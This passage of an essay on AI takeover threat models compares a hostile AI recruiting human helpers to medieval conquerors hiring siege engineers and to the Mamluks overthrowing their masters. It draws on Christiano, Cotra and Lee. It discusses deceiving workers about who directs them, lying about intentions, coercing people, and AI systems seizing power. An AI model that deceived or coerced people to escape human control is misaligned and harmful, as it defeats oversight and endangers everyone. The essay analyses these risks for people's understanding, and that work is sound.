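The main reply to Lee is that an AI may not have to start from nothing. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the route to catastrophe he considers most likely, in which AI systems already design and run factories, warehouses and data centres before anything goes wrong. They also make most financial trades, would fight any war, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems for bad behaviour. In such a world, a factory would already have its permit, a human chief executive, and workers who think they are still making ordinary products.

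Lee comes close to agreeing. He told one reader that if people put AI in charge of everything, they could well be in trouble when it turned against them, and that the right response was not to give it control of weapons and other key infrastructure. So he and Christiano disagree less about what a clever AI could do than about how much control companies and governments will give it.

This difference greatly weakens the analogy. An AI hiding on rented servers would have nothing like the conqueror's earlier victories, and the history gives little reason to expect it to accomplish anything large. An AI that already runs a firm's purchasing or its machines would be in a much better position, but only because people had put it there.

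### Do the helpers know whom they serve?

A Chinese engineer aiming a catapult at a Jin city knew who employed him and could see what his work was for, but specialists enlisted by an AI might not know who they are working for or how their work will be used.

For simple jobs, it helps the AI if workers don't know who is directing them. One of Lee's readers gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers take items off shelves and pack them as a computer directs. If a hostile AI took over the computer, the workers would have no obvious way to tell. The reader imagines it sending toy robots and drones to gullible people, who would assemble them and switch them on. Lee apparently replied that these were good examples, but that he had trouble seeing how anyone would get from there to taking over the world.

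A technician who has been misled about his employer may discover the truth during a long job and quit. An engineer who joined the Mongols had already accepted the worst thing about his employer, so he was unlikely to learn anything later that would make him leave. An AI that needed help with work as long and demanding as siege engineering would therefore be worse off than the conqueror in this respect, though it would be better off for a short task such as carrying a parcel.

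### Why help something that threatens everyone?

A conqueror could offer an engineer a good life under his rule, and the offer was believable partly because he would soon need engineers for the next city. Someone who thought an AI meant to kill everybody would have no use for its money, and if she knew it planned to replace its helpers with robots, she would have no reason to trust its promises either.

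But she might not believe the job is dangerous, or might think the danger very unlikely. Suppose she puts the chance that her anonymous customer is a hostile AI at 1 per cent, and thinks that if it is, her contribution raises the chance of disaster by one in a thousand. By her estimate, taking the job adds one in 100,000 to her risk of dying, which is roughly the risk of driving a thousand miles on American roads. Many people would accept that for a few thousand dollars. The same risk falls on eight billion other people, but a selfish helper can ignore them. She may also tell herself that if she refuses, somebody else will do it.

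The AI might also want power without wanting anyone dead. It could then offer its helpers wealth and position under its rule, much as conquerors did. The helpers would have to trust the offer, since the AI would have no record of keeping promises and no court could enforce them.

So this difference rules out very little. If an AI hostile to everyone were open about its aim, few specialists would willingly help it, apart from people who shared that aim. It would have to lie to the rest about its intentions.

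### From know-how to labour

The Mongols had tens of thousands of men who could pull ropes and needed a few who could design a siege engine. An AI might instead have the technical knowledge and need people for the manual work. Models already answer written troubleshooting questions better than most virologists, but they still need somebody to do the lab work.

This makes recruiting easier in one way, because far more people can follow instructions than can design a catapult, and RentAHuman had thousands of them for every agent. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk at METR, suggests that an AI population could rely on unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever it tells them. Lee agrees that a whole society could work like this at least a decade before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes that nobody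 would put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with perhaps only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee thinks it would take possibly tens of millions of people, because the leftover jobs are so far apart. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99 per cent of a task, someone still has to be at that mine to do the other 1 per cent. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

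The essay *The Industrial Explosion* is more optimistic, predicting that people working under an AI's direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robot factories take over. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gives this forecast little support, although the trial used mid-2025 models and left the novices in charge.

Siege engineers are a poor guide to how an AI might recruit a large workforce. Qubilai asked Persia for two engineers, but an AI that needed tens of millions of workers could not recruit them secretly. It would have to employ them openly through ordinary companies, or already rule them. The conquistadors are a closer parallel, since local allies supplied nearly all the fighters at Tenochtitlan. But those allies knew whom they were fighting and had their own reasons to fight.

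The analogy still works for a small project. If an AI needed five people to run an experiment, it would be short of trained people rather than a large workforce, and a recruiter could find five.

### How long could an AI depend on people?

The Mongols ruled for generations while relying on other peoples' engineers, and an AI that only wanted to rule might do the same. But RAND's team concluded that an AI that wanted everyone dead would first need to be able to manage without people.

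Cotra calls this milestone self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AI systems that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every person had died. It would need robots to repair the power supply and the buildings that house its chips. Eventually it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. Cotra adds that AI systems might reach this milestone partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed.

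In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she divides the path into three stages. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can barely keep producing without people, "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow it down more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. By this standard, no major industry has reached even the first stage. Tractors have made farmers much more productive, but if every farmer disappeared tomorrow, there would be no harvest.

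Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts come largely from watching robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They seemed to work so well that he wrote they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects repairs, staffing and thin profits. He also expects that for most jobs, bolting a simple robot to the floor and paying a person to bring it parts will be cheaper than building a humanoid robot that can do the job and fetch the parts. Companies could automate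 99 per cent of the work this way and still need people to operate.

Tacit knowledge is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks everyone else might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems to do those jobs, because chips are so profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first reply is convincing for chip factories, but less so for the many small suppliers whose work there is little reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill that gap, but they are the development Lee doubts most.

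Growth could be very fast once people were no longer needed. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply output about a thousandfold. But the calculation assumes full automation, so it doesn't help estimate how long the last 1 per cent will take to automate.

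Both forecasters rely mostly on informed judgement, but their disagreement matters because it concerns how long a hostile AI would have to keep people working and unsuspecting. That would be ten years on one forecast and fifty on the other, and even ten is a long time to hide a plan from the people who maintain its power supply.

The analogy could also become more apt over time if AI systems come to depend on fewer people. Cotra guesses that they now depend on tens of millions, far too many to recruit. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" would matter a great deal. The group an AI would need to recruit would then be about the size of a Mongol siege corps.

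### Are the AI systems the engineers?

The analogy casts the AI as the conqueror, but at present people usually do the hiring, and the AI system is the outside specialist that writes the code or manages the shop. With the roles reversed, people should worry about whether the specialist will turn on its employer.

Siege engineers seldom seem to have taken power from the rulers they served. The carpenter at Silos may have sabotaged his own catapult, and Orban left an emperor who couldn't pay him, but none of the engineers described earlier seized power. They had skill but no soldiers, so they would have had little chance.

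The main rival to the siege-engineer analogy comes from the online essay about the Mamluks of Egypt, who did take power from their masters. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of Turkic boys as slaves, had them converted to Islam and trained as cavalry, and relied on them against his rivals. He died in 1249, while a French crusade was invading Egypt. His son Turanshah arrived to take the throne and began to favour his own followers over his father's troops, and in May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

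The essay has this outline right, but its account of an elegant coup by soldiers who coordinated to overthrow their masters makes the Mamluks look more united than they were. Within four years of the coup, the new ruler Aybak, a Mamluk himself, had the leader of the main regiment murdered, and many of its men fled to Syria. Aybak's wife had him killed in 1257. Baybars, one of the exiles, became sultan in 1260 after he and others murdered his predecessor. The descendants of Sultan Qalawun then held the throne, with a few interruptions, for about a century after 1279, which contradicts the essay's claim that the rapid turnover of sultans kept any one family from establishing itself.

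The comparison is less neat after these corrections, but still not reassuring. The Mamluks quarrelled constantly and kept power for more than 250 years, so AI systems might not need to cooperate perfectly to keep people out of power. The Mamluks' training did instil loyalty, but largely to the man who had bought and raised them, and it didn't pass to his son. Developers who train an AI to be loyal should therefore ask what happens when a different person or company takes over.

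The Mamluks didn't need to recruit anyone to carry out their coup, because they were already the best soldiers in Egypt. An AI that writes software and answers emails is more like a siege engineer, who was useful and hard to replace but had no army. The systems in Christiano's scenario, which run factories and do the work of police and soldiers, are more like the Mamluks. An agent that a company trusts to hire staff could be both employee and recruiter.

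The Mamluks also show that new rulers can stay dependent on a supply of people from abroad for centuries without losing power. The sons of Mamluks were born free and mostly couldn't follow their fathers into the corps, so the sultans had to keep buying boys from abroad. Many came from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and Baybars cultivated good relations with the Byzantine emperor and the Mongols of that region, partly to keep the trade open.

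However, they are only one case, and a writer looking for a warning would naturally choose them. The Ottoman Janissaries, who began as a corps of enslaved Christian boys, are a less dramatic example. They deposed several sultans and killed one in 1622, but they always put another member of the same family on the throne. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

### Conquerors who failed

The siege-engineer cases are also selected for success, because people remember the conquerors who took the cities. Other armies acquired a missing skill and still failed, some never acquired it, and at least one succeeded without it.

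| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired the skill | Mongols at Xiangyang, 1273 | Avars at Constantinople, 626; Mongols in Japan, 1274 and 1281 |
| Went without it | Goths at Rome, 410 | Goths at Adrianople and Constantinople, 378 |

The Avars knew siegecraft by 626, however they learned it, and attacked Constantinople with siege towers and stone-throwers. The walls held, Byzantine ships destroyed the boats carrying the Avars' Slav troops, and the Avars gave up after about ten days.

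Recruiting specialists did not guarantee the Mongols victory. Korean and Chinese shipbuilders and sailors helped Qubilai defeat the Song, and he also used such men to carry his armies to Japan. Both invasions of Japan failed because of Japanese resistance and bad weather, including a typhoon that wrecked much of the second fleet.

The Goths are the clearest example of an army without engineers. In 378 they destroyed a Roman army near Adrianople and killed the emperor Valens. They then attacked the city and failed, and failed again at Constantinople. Their leader Fritigern had earlier advised them to leave fortified places alone, saying that he was at peace with walls. Victory made it easier to recruit engineers but didn't guarantee it, since the Goths still lacked the means to take a city after winning a great battle.

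Thirty-two years later, a Gothic army under Alaric did take Rome. Hunger had weakened the city, and someone seems to have opened a gate. As an analogy for AI, this may be the most worrying case in the table, because the Goths got in without learning siegecraft and needed only access, which one person may be able to provide.

These examples were not hard to find, and they show that recruiting specialists doesn't guarantee success, but they don't give a success rate because they are as hand-picked as the successes. A fair sample would select cases by how they began, without regard to outcome. A historian might take every army that attacked a walled town in one region over one century and had no siege engineers of its own at the start, then record whether each army looked for engineers, got them, and took the town.

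To estimate how much difference the engineers made, a researcher would also need to study armies that went without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24 of 40 armies with engineers took their towns, a rate of 60 per cent. Those 24 successes would look impressive on their own. But if 33 of 60 armies without engineers also succeeded, their rate was 55 per cent, and the engineers may have made very little difference. Even the five-point gap might have another cause, since stronger armies found it easier to recruit engineers. The researcher would have to compare armies of similar strength, and couldn't treat a hundred Mongol sieges as a hundred independent tests.

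The best place to start is probably the defenders' records. An army that failed to take a town had little reason to write about the siege, but the townspeople often wrote about it and sometimes thanked a saint for their escape. This is why an account of the siege of Thessalonica survives in a collection of miracle stories.
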